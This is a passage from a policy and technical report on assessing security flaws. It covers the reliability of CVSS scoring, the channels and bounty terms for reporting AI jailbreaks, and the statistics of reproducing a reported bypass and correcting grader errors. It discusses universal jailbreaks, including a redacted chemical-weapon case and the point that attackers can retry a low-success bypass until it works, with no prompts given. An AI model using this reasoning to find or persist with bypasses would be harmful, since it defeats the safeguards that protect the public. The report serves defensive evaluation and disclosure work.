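These disagreements can change a flaw's severity level. One example is a cross-site scripting flaw that anyone on the internet can exploit without an account to expose and alter a little data. Under the version 3.1 formula, it gets 5.4 (medium) if the scorer chooses Required for user interaction and Unchanged for scope, but 7.2 (high) if the scorer chooses None and Changed. A company that starts by patching every flaw scored 7.0 or higher would include this one only under the second score.

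Nine months later, 59 of the participants took a second survey, in which each rescored two flaws from the first survey and scored two new ones. Among them, 68% changed the severity level of at least one flaw. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed. Severity rose in 27 cases and fell in 24, so the scorers had not simply become stricter.

Experience made no measurable difference to accuracy. Participants who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% had never read them. Better guidance during scoring might therefore help more than hiring more experienced scorers.

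The results may overstate disagreement in ordinary work, because the researchers chose metrics known to cause trouble and participants scored alone. At work, more than half of them had colleagues who always or often reviewed their scores. But the survey didn't focus on the three damage metrics, which depend heavily on how an organisation uses the software. Participants left 67 comments saying they lacked the context to judge the damage.

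Wunder and colleagues summarise two earlier studies that compared people's ratings with those in the US National Vulnerability Database, run by NIST. Holm and Afridi (2015) had 384 participants score ten flaws each with CVSS version 2, and 38% of the ratings fell into a different severity level from the official one. Allodi and colleagues (2020) gave 73 people 30 flaws to score. Computer science students were less accurate than security students and professionals, whose scores still varied widely. Allodi's team left out the Scope metric because CVSS's designers disagreed about it.

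A participant can differ from the official score without being wrong. Some professionals in the 2020/21 survey complained that the database itself doesn't strictly follow FIRST's guidelines.

### Severity is not risk

The main objection to CVSS is that people use it to measure risk. FIRST itself says that CVSS measures severity, and that organisations should also consider other factors, such as possible injuries and financial losses. Yet 59% of participants in the 2020/21 survey used it to decide which flaws to fix first, and only 55% used the optional scores that account for changing threats and local conditions.

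Choosing which flaws to fix by severity alone wastes a lot of work. Empirical Security calculates that a rule to fix every flaw with a score of 7.0 or more would cover over half of all published flaws, and attackers will use only a small fraction of those. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing by CVSS score no better than choosing at random. That finding is about predicting attacks, which the Base Score isn't designed to do, and a flaw can be severe even if no attacker ever uses it.

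The second objection, made by Spring and colleagues (2018), is that the formula's arithmetic has no empirical or theoretical justification. "Low" and "High" are ranks with no defined distance between them, but the formula gives them numerical weights, multiplies them, and in one place raises the result to the fifteenth power. A score of 8.0 therefore doesn't mean twice the harm of a 4.0, and the decimal place suggests a precision that the scorers don't have. Spring's team later developed SSVC, which avoids the problem by never turning the answers into numbers.

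Version 4.0 answers part of this objection, since its scores come from expert comparisons. But experts can agree on a ranking that doesn't match real damage. Spring and colleagues also criticised earlier versions for neglecting human life, for example in scoring flaws in medical devices.

Supporters reply that a rough common scale is still better than none. Most participants in the 2020/21 survey thought scores differed between raters, but most still found CVSS useful. They valued it for explaining severity to customers and for rough guidance on priorities. One participant called it a "veneer of objectivity" but still considered it better than the alternatives.

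The reply is convincing when scores are used for a first sorting. Scorers can tell a flaw as severe as Log4Shell from a trivial one despite some disagreement about the metrics, and participants reported a median of five minutes per assessment. The reply is much weaker when an organisation attaches an automatic deadline to a score of 7.0, because ordinary disagreement can put the same flaw above or below that threshold.

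The individual answers are often more useful than the total. If one vendor scores a vulnerability 5.4 and another scores it 7.2, they can compare their answers and may find that they differ only on Scope and User Interaction. The total can also hide the fact that a scorer picked answers to reach a score they had already decided on. One participant in the survey knowingly gave the wrong answer for Attack Vector, choosing Physical to lower a minor weakness to a score that seemed sensible.

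### Who scores a flaw while others wait

NIST analysed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, according to The Hacker News (2026). That is fewer than half the number catalogued in 2026 by mid-November. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference in April that "our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

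NIST's one-business-day target for analysis covers only flaws in the KEV catalogue. A low-priority flaw may wait indefinitely, though anyone can email NIST to request an analysis.

In the meantime, the first score often comes from the organisation that issued the flaw's catalogue number. That organisation may be the product's maker, as Apache was for Log4j, and its score may remain the only one. For Log4Shell, Apache gave only a rating of "critical". CISA added the full set of CVSS answers, and its SSVC assessment in the record dates from February 2025, more than three years after the emergency.

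Automation could shorten these waits. In August 2026 NIST asked the public how to modernise its database for AI-assisted vulnerability research (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). A language model could read a flaw's description and suggest an answer for each metric in seconds, leaving an analyst to check the doubtful ones.

Such a model would be hard to grade because the human scores are inconsistent. If its developers train it on past scores, it may learn the database's mistakes about Scope and repeat them reliably. A fair test would use cases for which FIRST has published the correct answers and reasons, keep those cases out of the training data, and run each one several times. The test would also need to include incomplete descriptions, since a model that fills in missing facts with plausible guesses could produce a confident score for a flaw that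 nobody has confirmed.

Using the vendor's score is quick, and the vendor usually knows the product best. But a vendor scoring its own flaw has an interest in a low number, and without a second score from NIST, customers may have nothing to compare it with. If the vendor publishes the value it chose for each metric, outsiders can at least challenge the judgments behind the score.

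## Who reports AI vulnerabilities, through which channels, and how far reports can be trusted

People who report flaws have their own interests, just as vendors do. Amazon, for example, had invested in Anthropic and sold access to its models. An assessor with only hours to decide can't investigate these motives. They matter little if the report contains prompts that anyone can run, but more for claims that nobody can check quickly, such as how many other people know the technique.

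### What reporters know and want

Independent researchers often know a technique better than anyone else, because they have spent days refining it. They can't see the developer's logs, so they don't know whether criminals already use it. Most want a fix, credit or money. If a bounty rises with severity, they also have a reason to exaggerate the severity.

People rarely find severe vulnerabilities, even when many of them look. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a contest in which 339 participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions with a guarded model. Four teams won money, and only one of them passed all eight levels with a single universal jailbreak. HackerOne, which runs reporting programmes for other companies, hosted the contest.

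Customers come across failures during ordinary work. They seldom have a reason to invent one, but their reports tend to be incomplete. A customer who uses Claude inside another company's coding tool may not know which model answered or whose safeguards failed.

A competitor has the staff to reproduce a bypass and can try it on its own models, but it also gains customers if a rival's model goes offline. An assessor can run a competitor's prompts as they would anyone else's and give less weight to the competitor's opinion of how serious the result is.

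Government institutes such as UK AISI have skilled testers and privileged access, so their findings may overstate what a criminal can do. An institute may also know from intelligence that a hostile group is interested in a model. If it can't share the evidence, the developer can't check that claim, even though it is the most urgent part of the report.

### Where a reporter can take a jailbreak

By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Their three main programmes have very different terms:

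| Programme | What it accepts | Who can take part | Highest reward | Can the reporter publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Yes, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
| Anthropic's Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal jailbreaks that yield detailed information on biological threats | Accepted applicants | $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
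| OpenAI's Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks that defeat its biosafety challenge | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | No, a non-disclosure agreement covers prompts, answers and findings |

Anthropic opened the cyber programme after the Fable 5 shutdown. In June, it also announced that it was creating a team to watch its main jailbreak channels around the clock. Constant monitoring matters for a report sent on a Friday evening, because under its ordinary bug bounty Anthropic promises only to acknowledge a report within three business days.

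The two biological programmes run continuously. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* gives accepted researchers a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a copy of the guarded model. OpenAI (2026) made its programme permanent in July and raised the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000. The published terms of both programmes mention only biology, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe them as also covering chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Someone who finds a jailbreak for chemical weapons therefore has no obvious programme to join.

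Barton-Cooper and Gleave also argue that a researcher outside these programmes has nowhere to disclose such a jailbreak safely. That is an overstatement for Anthropic, because the company's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offers a form for universal biological jailbreaks and its May 2026 bug bounty policy gives an email address for other jailbreaks.

A reporting address helps only if someone acts on the reports sent to it. SpaceXAI also has one, but when Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, the only response was automated. The report's screenshots included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Google users can click "thumbs down" on an answer or report a legal problem, but neither option has room to describe a method that works across many questions.

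OpenAI also launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March (OpenAI, 2026). It covers attacks that hijack a customer's AI agent, leaks of company information and ways around account bans. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI may reward other flaws that lead directly to harm and have a clear remedy. In November the company raised rewards in its separate programme for software flaws, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). Neither change created a public channel for reporting universal jailbreaks.

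### A survey of 264 vendors

Many companies besides the leading developers exclude jailbreaks. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the published disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products. They took the companies from lists by the market-research firm Gartner, searched bounty platforms and company websites for policies, and tracked changes to them up to August 2025.

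- 96 vendors (36%) had no public channel for reporting any vulnerability.
- 40% paid for valid reports.
- 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities at all.
- 11 policies mentioned jailbreaks, and three of those accepted them.
- 10 of the 14 mentions of prompt injection put it in scope.

Vendors were most willing to accept flaws that break a familiar security rule, such as one that lets a customer read another's data. Even vendors that welcome AI reports may exclude jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues count Google and Meta among the nine "active supporters" of AI reports because both explain in detail which AI flaws they want reported.

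The figures on jailbreaks come from very few policies, and the researchers could not see the private programmes through which Anthropic and OpenAI take most reports of universal jailbreaks. A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI may still act on a report. Cursor, which makes coding software, has fixed prompt injections although its policy doesn't mention them.

Since August 2025, Anthropic has opened its cyber programme, and OpenAI has added a public bounty for safety issues and a permanent one for biological risks. These changes at two companies are weak evidence about the other 262. Under ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard for the security of AI systems, developers and operators should publish a clear vulnerability disclosure policy. Wide adoption would help with vendors that have no reporting channel, but a clear policy can still exclude jailbreaks.

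### Why developers turn jailbreaks away

Piao and colleagues collected the reasons vendors give. Google objects that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. OpenAI has argued that such problems are not separate flaws that engineers can fix directly. Meta excludes results that nobody can reproduce consistently. Eight vendors pointed to a lack of demonstrable impact, and seven said the model was behaving as expected.

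Some of these reasons are good. Many jailbreaks only make a model swear or repeat what a search engine would find, and a company that paid for each one would spend too much time reviewing them. Requiring reports to show real harm avoids this problem without excluding serious cases.

Google's argument about the user's own session is much weaker. It comes from ordinary web security, where people who attack their own accounts hurt nobody else. But a person who gets help with a weapon in their own session can harm other people. The difficulty of a complete fix doesn't justify refusing the information either, because the developer could still close the accounts of people who use the technique or warn other companies.

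### Non-disclosure agreements

Anyone who joins one of the biological programmes must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Under Anthropic's terms, participants may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need the company's consent to reveal any jailbreak, including one that Anthropic has already fixed.

There is a clear case for secrecy here, because participants receive dangerous questions, learn about the classifiers and may produce answers that would help someone make a weapon. Publishing the test questions would also force Anthropic to write new ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that full prompts and harmful answers should stay confidential.

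They object to NDAs that never expire and make no exception for governments or other developers. A universal jailbreak may work on several companies' models, but a researcher who reports it to one company under an NDA may not be free to warn the rest. The same restriction could slow a government's assessment, because officials may learn nothing from the researcher until the developer gives permission.

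Anthropic's cyber programme shows that a developer can do without these restrictions. Participants sign no NDA and may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that political pressure after the shutdown explains the difference. The subject matter may also have contributed, since operators can patch a software flaw after a leak but nobody can recall leaked instructions for a pathogen. That would justify keeping the instructions secret, but not the fact that someone found a jailbreak and the company fixed it.

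Bug bounty programmes for software can also restrict disclosure. Anthropic's ordinary bug bounty asks researchers not to tell any third party that a flaw exists until the company gives written permission. They may still report similar flaws in other companies' services.

### Legal protection for testers

To test a safeguard, a researcher has to ask the model for things that the developer's usage policy prohibits. The developer could close the researcher's account or, in principle, sue. Many companies therefore publish a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow the rules. Piao and colleagues found safe harbours in 67% of the policies that mention AI vulnerabilities, compared with 18% of those that don't.

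A safe harbour may not protect somebody who tests for jailbreaks. Anthropic's ordinary policy promises not to take legal action over research that follows it, but puts jailbreaks out of scope. Anthropic also decides, in its "sole determination", whether the researcher acted in good faith. Cohen and Sherrets write in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that HackerOne has long argued for stronger legal protection of independent researchers.

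Developers have reason to be careful, because a good-faith tester's prompts can look exactly like an attacker's, and a criminal whose account the developer closes could claim to have been doing research. Registration solves much of the problem. In Anthropic's ordinary bounty, researchers must create accounts with a HackerOne email address and attach their HackerOne name to each request, so staff can tell them apart from other users.

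However, no company can waive the criminal law. Possessing sexual images of children may be illegal even for someone who only wants to show that a model produced them, so anyone reporting such a case needs to go to the appropriate authorities rather than send the evidence to a bounty programme.

### Developers that grade reports on their own products

Anthropic uses an internal rubric to decide what a biological jailbreak is worth, at its "sole criteria and discretion". Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that researchers can't see such rubrics and that developers apply different ones. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several leading developers, but the developers dispute its severity ratings, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee they will act.

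A developer may worry about lawsuits as well as its reputation. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a company's written record of a risk could later help someone prove negligence. A developer creates such a record if it rates a reported vulnerability as severe and then doesn't fix it.

The developer has some advantages as a grader because it has the logs and knows what its classifiers should block. Outside graders would need dangerous material to grade biology vulnerabilities, and attackers might learn from an overly detailed public rubric which parts of an answer matter most. A reporter whose reward depends on the grade isn't neutral either.

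Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a public rubric that an expert in the subject could apply, with appeals to an independent specialist. The developer's leaders could overrule the specialist, but the developer would have to publish how often they did. This seems a fair compromise, because the developer keeps the final decision and outsiders can see whether it regularly rejects independent advice. Anthropic has published its draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks and invited criticism.

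A developer that rejects a claim can also give a reason that others can check. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic rejected a hacker's public claim about Fable 5 in June, arguing that the technique had not got past the separate classifiers. Anthropic notifies users when a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, so someone making such a claim can check part of that argument.

### Intermediaries, and which of them operate

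A neutral body could pass a report to every affected developer and give officials a second opinion. Several exist or are under discussion:

| Intermediary | What it does or would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FLARE-AI | Turns one form into a report for many recipients | Demo since July 2026, with delivery to a few organisations |
| CERT/CC | Reviews reports and coordinates disclosure | Operating for software, and linked to FLARE-AI |
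| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Lets member developers share jailbreaks | In force, but the extent of its use isn't public |
| Disclosure Coordination Center | Would pass AI flaw reports to those affected | Proposal |
| Jailbreak clearinghouse | Would grade reports, notify developers and pay researchers | Proposal |
| CAISI and NSA process | Would reproduce and assess jailbreaks for the US government | Proposal |
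| Clearinghouse under the June 2026 executive order | Handles cybersecurity vulnerabilities across US agencies | Unconfirmed |

FLARE-AI is free software for reporting AI flaws, from a group of universities and other organisations. Before building it, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026, *FLARE-AI*) compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. A reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The form then shows only the questions that fit the case. Six fields are compulsory, and a thorough reporter can fill in up to 30.

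The reporter can download the finished report without leaving a copy on the server, or choose who should receive it. When the tool came out, delivery to most recipients did not yet work because only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*).

One reporting route leads to VINCE, CERT/CC's case-handling system. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, experts at CERT/CC and the university's AI security response team review incoming reports and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI speeds up triage, and Longpre and colleagues list that as future work.

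The Disclosure Coordination Center is a proposal from the same research community. Myers's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* describes talks with possible partners about a pilot.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse to pass on messages, verify reporters' identities, hire specialists to check dangerous answers, and publish how long each developer takes to fix a jailbreak. Developers would pay for the bounties. The clearinghouse would need excellent security and biologists available at short notice, so it would cost far more than an online form.

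CNAS proposes a standing process run by CAISI and the NSA. The two agencies would also meet developers every month to track changes in attacks and defences, and would decide when a jailbreak can be made public. This would give officials their own technical findings before an emergency decision. But a government that can restrict a model is not a neutral coordinator, so some researchers may prefer to report elsewhere.

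The executive order of 2 June 2026, Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security, also provides for a clearinghouse. Anthropic describes it as an "interagency cybersecurity vulnerability clearinghouse" established under section 2(d) and has promised to take part, but this doesn't show that the clearinghouse was receiving reports. The name suggests that it covers software flaws, such as those a powerful model might discover, and it is unclear whether a jailbreak of the model itself would count. Anthropic has also promised, independently of the clearinghouse, to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks.

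For now, someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several models has to contact most of the developers one by one.

### What a report must contain

An assessor can begin testing within minutes if the report has everything needed to repeat the result. At a minimum, that means six things:

| Item | Why the assessor needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact inputs, with every message and file in order | A small change in wording can make a jailbreak fail |
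| Model version, and the website, app or programming interface used | Safeguards can differ between versions and products |
| Settings, such as reasoning mode and connected tools | The model may behave differently under other settings |
| Number of attempts, including failures | Three successes in three attempts mean something else than three in 300 |
| Full outputs | A screenshot can leave out a refusal or a serious mistake |
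| Date and time, with the time zone | The developer can find the conversation and see which safeguards were active |

Many existing forms omit some of this information. Longpre and colleagues found that forms ranged from seven fields in OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd to 53 in MITRE's. Most systems either collected only the model's name or left the other details to an open text box. Developers told the researchers they also need the model's version, how the user accessed it and, because local laws differ, the user's location.

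The model version matters particularly for Fable 5, because a reporter who misses the notice that a request was blocked could mistake the weaker model's answer for a Fable 5 jailbreak. The time also matters, because staff may be unable to find the original conversation after the 30-day retention period ends.

Reporters can easily leave out failed attempts, since they want to show what worked. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that reports include statistics on how often the bad output appears. OpenAI's public safety bounty requires attacks that hijack agents to work at least half the time. That is a reasonable condition for payment but would be a poor test of danger, since attackers can retry.

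A seventh item, whether the reporter has told anyone else or plans to publish, helps recipients judge urgency. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that this was critical for deciding what to handle first, but only CERT/CC and Google asked for it on their forms.

Developers can encourage better reports by paying for them. In its programme for software flaws, OpenAI now multiplies the basic reward for a high-quality report. According to Pogorelec, OpenAI reasons that a reliable demonstration isolates the flaw and shows when an attacker can exploit it. Under its ordinary bounty, Anthropic instead withholds payment for reports that staff can't reproduce, and staff may close theoretical reports written by AI without further work.

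A complete report on a biological jailbreak is itself dangerous. The reporter should send it through a protected channel and give officials who don't need the model's answers a version that omits them.

### What gets lost on the way

Suppose a researcher writes that a technique worked in four of 60 attempts on one version of a model, and that an expert had to correct the results. The researcher's manager tells the chief executive that the model can sometimes be made to write attack code. The chief executive tells a minister that the model has been jailbroken. Nobody has lied, but the minister doesn't know the success rate, the version or the need for an expert.

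Public accounts of Amazon's findings were similarly incomplete. David Sacks spoke of a cyberweapon, while The Register's *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt* reduced the technique to a three-word prompt. Neither mentions that the researchers used known or planted flaws, which makes the finding less alarming, or that the model wrote working exploit code in one case, which shows it wasn't harmless.

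A verbal report also prevents the developer from helping, because staff can't run a summary, search the logs for it or train a classifier on it. If they reply that they see no problem, the official may think they are being evasive, when they may not know which behaviour the official means.

A trusted messenger doesn't make up for missing prompts. The chief executive may be honest and know the business well but not have seen the test. An official who gets a call from the chief executive can ask for the written report and the phone number of the person who ran the test. The official can also ask about the six items in the table during the call. A caller who can't answer any of those questions is probably passing on someone else's conclusion.

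### How much a quick check can tell

Even with a complete report, the first check will make mistakes. The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose 5% of reports are severe, and a quick check flags 90% of the severe ones but also wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 reports:

- 50 are severe, and the check flags 45 of them.
- 950 are not severe, and the check flags 95 of them.
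- The check therefore flags 140 reports, of which 45 are severe.

A flagged report is severe with a probability of 45/140, or about 32%. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

P(severe | flagged) = (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32

The check catches 90% of severe reports, but only 45 of the 140 reports it flags are severe. Reports that aren't severe are 19 times as common, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the flags. The check is more reliable when it doesn't flag a report. Only five of the 860 unflagged reports are severe, or about 0.6%, though with biological weapons even that may be too many to ignore.

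A reporter's record changes the starting figure. With the same check, the results would be:

| Share of this source's reports that are severe | Chance that a flagged report is severe |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 30% | 79% |

A government institute that rarely reports anything minor might belong in the bottom row of the table, and an open web form in the top row. Receiving many worthless AI-written reports would move a channel up the table. If 4,000 of them were added to the original 1,000 reports, the 50 severe reports would make up only 1% of the total, and staff would have to examine 540 flagged reports instead of 140.

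A second check helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. With the same error rates, it would flag 40 or 41 of the 45 severe reports and nine or ten of the 95 others, which raises the probability that a report flagged by both checks is severe to 81%. If both checks rely on the same misleading screenshot, the second adds almost nothing.

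## Reproducing a reported bypass

The most useful second check on a report is to rerun its prompts, because the result doesn't depend on the reporter's honesty. Software analysts can set a strict standard for reproduction. In CyberGym, a test of AI agents, an agent must produce one input that crashes the faulty version of a program but not the patched version (*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, 2026). Jailbreaks seldom allow such a clean test. The prompts in an accurate report can fail on the first 20 attempts, and those in a false report can appear to succeed because the grader made a mistake.

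### Why the same prompt gives different results

A language model picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely ones. One early token can determine whether the model starts by refusing or by helping.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, at four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got different verdicts (refusal, partial help or full help) on different runs. The requests didn't include a jailbreak, and the most unstable ones in one model were about copyright, so the figures don't apply directly to a guarded model asked about weapons.

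A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally likely, other users' traffic can therefore change which one the software picks.

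Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that an open model gave 80 different answers when asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size did not affect the results, all 1,000 answers matched. The rewritten calculations were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate test.

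Anyone who runs a model on their own machines can use this method, but customers of commercial services can't. Some services let customers fix the seed, the starting number for the random choices. That helps, but *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) found that OpenAI's answers still diverged occasionally with fixed seeds.

**Silent updates.** A developer can change a model, its classifiers or its instructions without telling anyone. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offer version names, but none gives outsiders a way to verify that the model they are using is the one in the published safety tests. A name can also be reused, as when "deepseek-chat" referred to ten successive documented DeepSeek releases in 19 months.

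In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) describe a cheap way to detect such changes. They sent 189 services a very short prompt every hour for more than four months and compared the probabilities of the first token in the reply. On Fireworks, a hosting company, they detected changes at a rate of 2.2 per service per year, so a change in any given week is unlikely. Checking one service hourly for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices. The method doesn't reveal what changed, and only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return the necessary probabilities.

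Developers are much more likely to change their systems after a report arrives. If a developer starts blocking a technique on Friday night, an official who tests it on Saturday may wrongly conclude that the reporter made it up. The official should ask what the developer has changed since the report, and when.

The same model can behave differently in a chat app and through an API, because each product may add its own hidden system prompt and classifiers. According to Abraham and Bucknall, none of the seven companies that offer both discloses exactly which model version its chatbot uses. They also note that Microsoft's Azure service adds a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API doesn't have.

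**Account-level safeguards.** A developer may give vetted customers looser safeguards, or restrict an account that keeps sending prohibited requests. A bypass that works for a trusted security company may therefore fail for a new customer. The assessor's own testing can also distort the result. If the developer restricts the account after 40 attempts, the next 260 failures are not evidence that the prompt is ineffective.

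**Conversation history.** A model's answer depends on the whole conversation, including any files and earlier refusals. Some products also give the model notes from previous chats. An assessor who copies only the last message does not recreate the reported conditions.

### What to hold fixed, and what to ask the developer

An outsider can control many of these conditions but can't see all of them:

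| Condition | What an outside assessor can do | What only the developer's records can show |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Copy the reporter's settings and repeat the test | Settings the product doesn't display |
| Model version | Request the exact dated version | Which version answered |
| Hidden instructions | Use the same app or interface | The full instructions in force at the time |
| Classifiers | Record every refusal and block notice | Which classifier ran, its score and its threshold |
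| Account | Use the same type of account, then a new one | Permissions or restrictions on the reporter's account |
| History | Start afresh and replay every message and file | Anything the product added from memory |

The developer should first look up the reporter's original conversation. If the logs show that the deployed model gave the reported answer, the event happened, even if nobody can repeat it. The developer can then replay the conversation with the safeguards in use at the time. An official can't do either without the developer's help, so a failed outside test is weaker evidence against the report than a failed replay by the developer. But the developer has an interest in the result, so an official may want someone from a government institute to watch the replay.

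Contracts can also make it harder to reproduce a bypass. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies have terms that restrict benchmarking, or that restrict competitive use in a way that could cover benchmarking. A rival company may need permission from the model's owner to test whether a jailbreak works.

The assessor also needs to send the same prohibited request without the bypass, as a control. If the model answers it anyway, the technique may contribute nothing. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sent an older Llama model 160 supposedly harmful requests without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on that model, though with a different grader. Much of that method's apparent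 success may have come from trying repeatedly.

### How many attempts are enough

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If all of them do fail, the assessor can exclude a success rate of *p* or more at 95% confidence once that chance is 5% or less, which means:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small rates this is roughly 3/*p*. The table compares the number of attempts an assessor needs with what happens in a short test and in a longer attack:

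| True success rate | Failures in a row needed to exclude it | Chance that 20 attempts show nothing | Chance that 100 attempts succeed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 12% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 59 | 36% | 99% |
| 1% | 299 | 82% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 98% | 10% |

If a bypass works on 1% of attempts, an assessor who tries it 20 times will usually see no successes, while an attacker who tries it 100 times will probably succeed at least once. A failure to reproduce a bypass therefore means little unless the assessor also reports the number of attempts.

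A single verified success shows that a bypass can work, but estimating how often it works takes many more attempts. If it works in four of 60 attempts, the observed rate is 6.7%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 16% by the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions. An attacker would need about 23 attempts for a 50% chance of succeeding at least once at the lower rate, and four at the higher rate.

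Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a reproduced failure is strong evidence that a model can produce a harmful answer, while a clean test is almost no evidence that it can't. But a clean test can be stronger evidence than a failure about how often a model fails. Kaur compares two possible failure rates, one half the other. If the higher rate is 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts is about 1.4 times as informative as a run with one harmful answer. If the higher rate is below about 0.13%, the run with one harmful answer is more informative.

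Kaur also calculates that testing stops being practical when the higher rate is below about one in 70,000, because even 100,000 clean attempts couldn't halve the odds that the higher rate is the true one. For biological weapons, where one success might matter, a developer can't rely on clean tests alone.

Larsen suggests far fewer repetitions, between one and ten runs per prompt, having found that one response matched a small Llama model's most common response 92.5% of the time across all temperatures. That is enough to learn what a model usually does, but a security assessor needs to know about the exceptions, because an attacker can discard 99 refusals and use the hundredth response.

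All these calculations assume independent attempts. Fifty retries in one conversation aren't independent, since each refusal becomes part of the next attempt's input. Starting a new conversation for each attempt helps, as does spreading attempts over several accounts that the developer has agreed to leave unrestricted.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Somebody has to decide whether each answer counts as a success. People can't read thousands of answers in an evening, so testers usually have another AI model grade them. Its sensitivity, *s*, is the share of real successes it recognises. Its false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of failures it wrongly marks as successes. If the true success rate is *a*, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the grader will on average report:

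q = s × a + f × (1 − a)

Solving for the true rate gives:

a = (q − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the grader marks 5% of all attempts as successes, including 90% of the real successes and 2% of the failures. The true success rate is then (0.05 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 3.4%. If the reported rate is no higher than the false-positive rate, grading errors could account for all the apparent successes.

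The corrected rate depends heavily on the estimate of *f*. In this example, a false-positive rate of 1% would imply a true success rate of 4.5%, and one of 4% would imply 1.2%. For a rare bypass, having a person read every answer the grader flags is safer. In 1,000 attempts, that person would read about 50 answers and find about 31 real successes. The grader would still have missed about three successes, so the person should also read a random sample of the answers it did not flag.

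Recent studies suggest that these mistakes are common:

- *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compared older graders with the majority verdict of three experts. The best agreed with the experts on 88% of answers, one missed 74% of the jailbreaks, and another had a false-positive rate of 23%.
- Larsen's two graders agreed on 89.1% of labels. After allowing for the agreement expected by chance, their score was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect.
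- In *MultiBreak* (2026), two newer graders gave attack success rates that differed by about 30% for the same two models.
- *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate correlation between graders and therefore reports its results under several of them.

Agreement of 88% or 89% can be useless when the event is rare. If a bypass works 1% of the time, a grader that labels every answer a refusal would be 99% accurate but would never detect a success.

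A grader's mistakes can also differ from one model to another. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true success rate of 50% and the grader is 80% accurate on each, but it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other because it makes different kinds of mistakes on them. They also cite real cases in which graders mistook a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 for harmful help and counted confused nonsense as a successful attack. Nonsense is a particular problem with techniques that work by confusing the model.

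An assessor should check the grader against human verdicts on the reported model's responses to the reported technique, rather than rely on the grader's published accuracy. Even a perfect verdict on whether the model complied does not establish whether its answer was correct or dangerous.

### Success rates that cannot be compared

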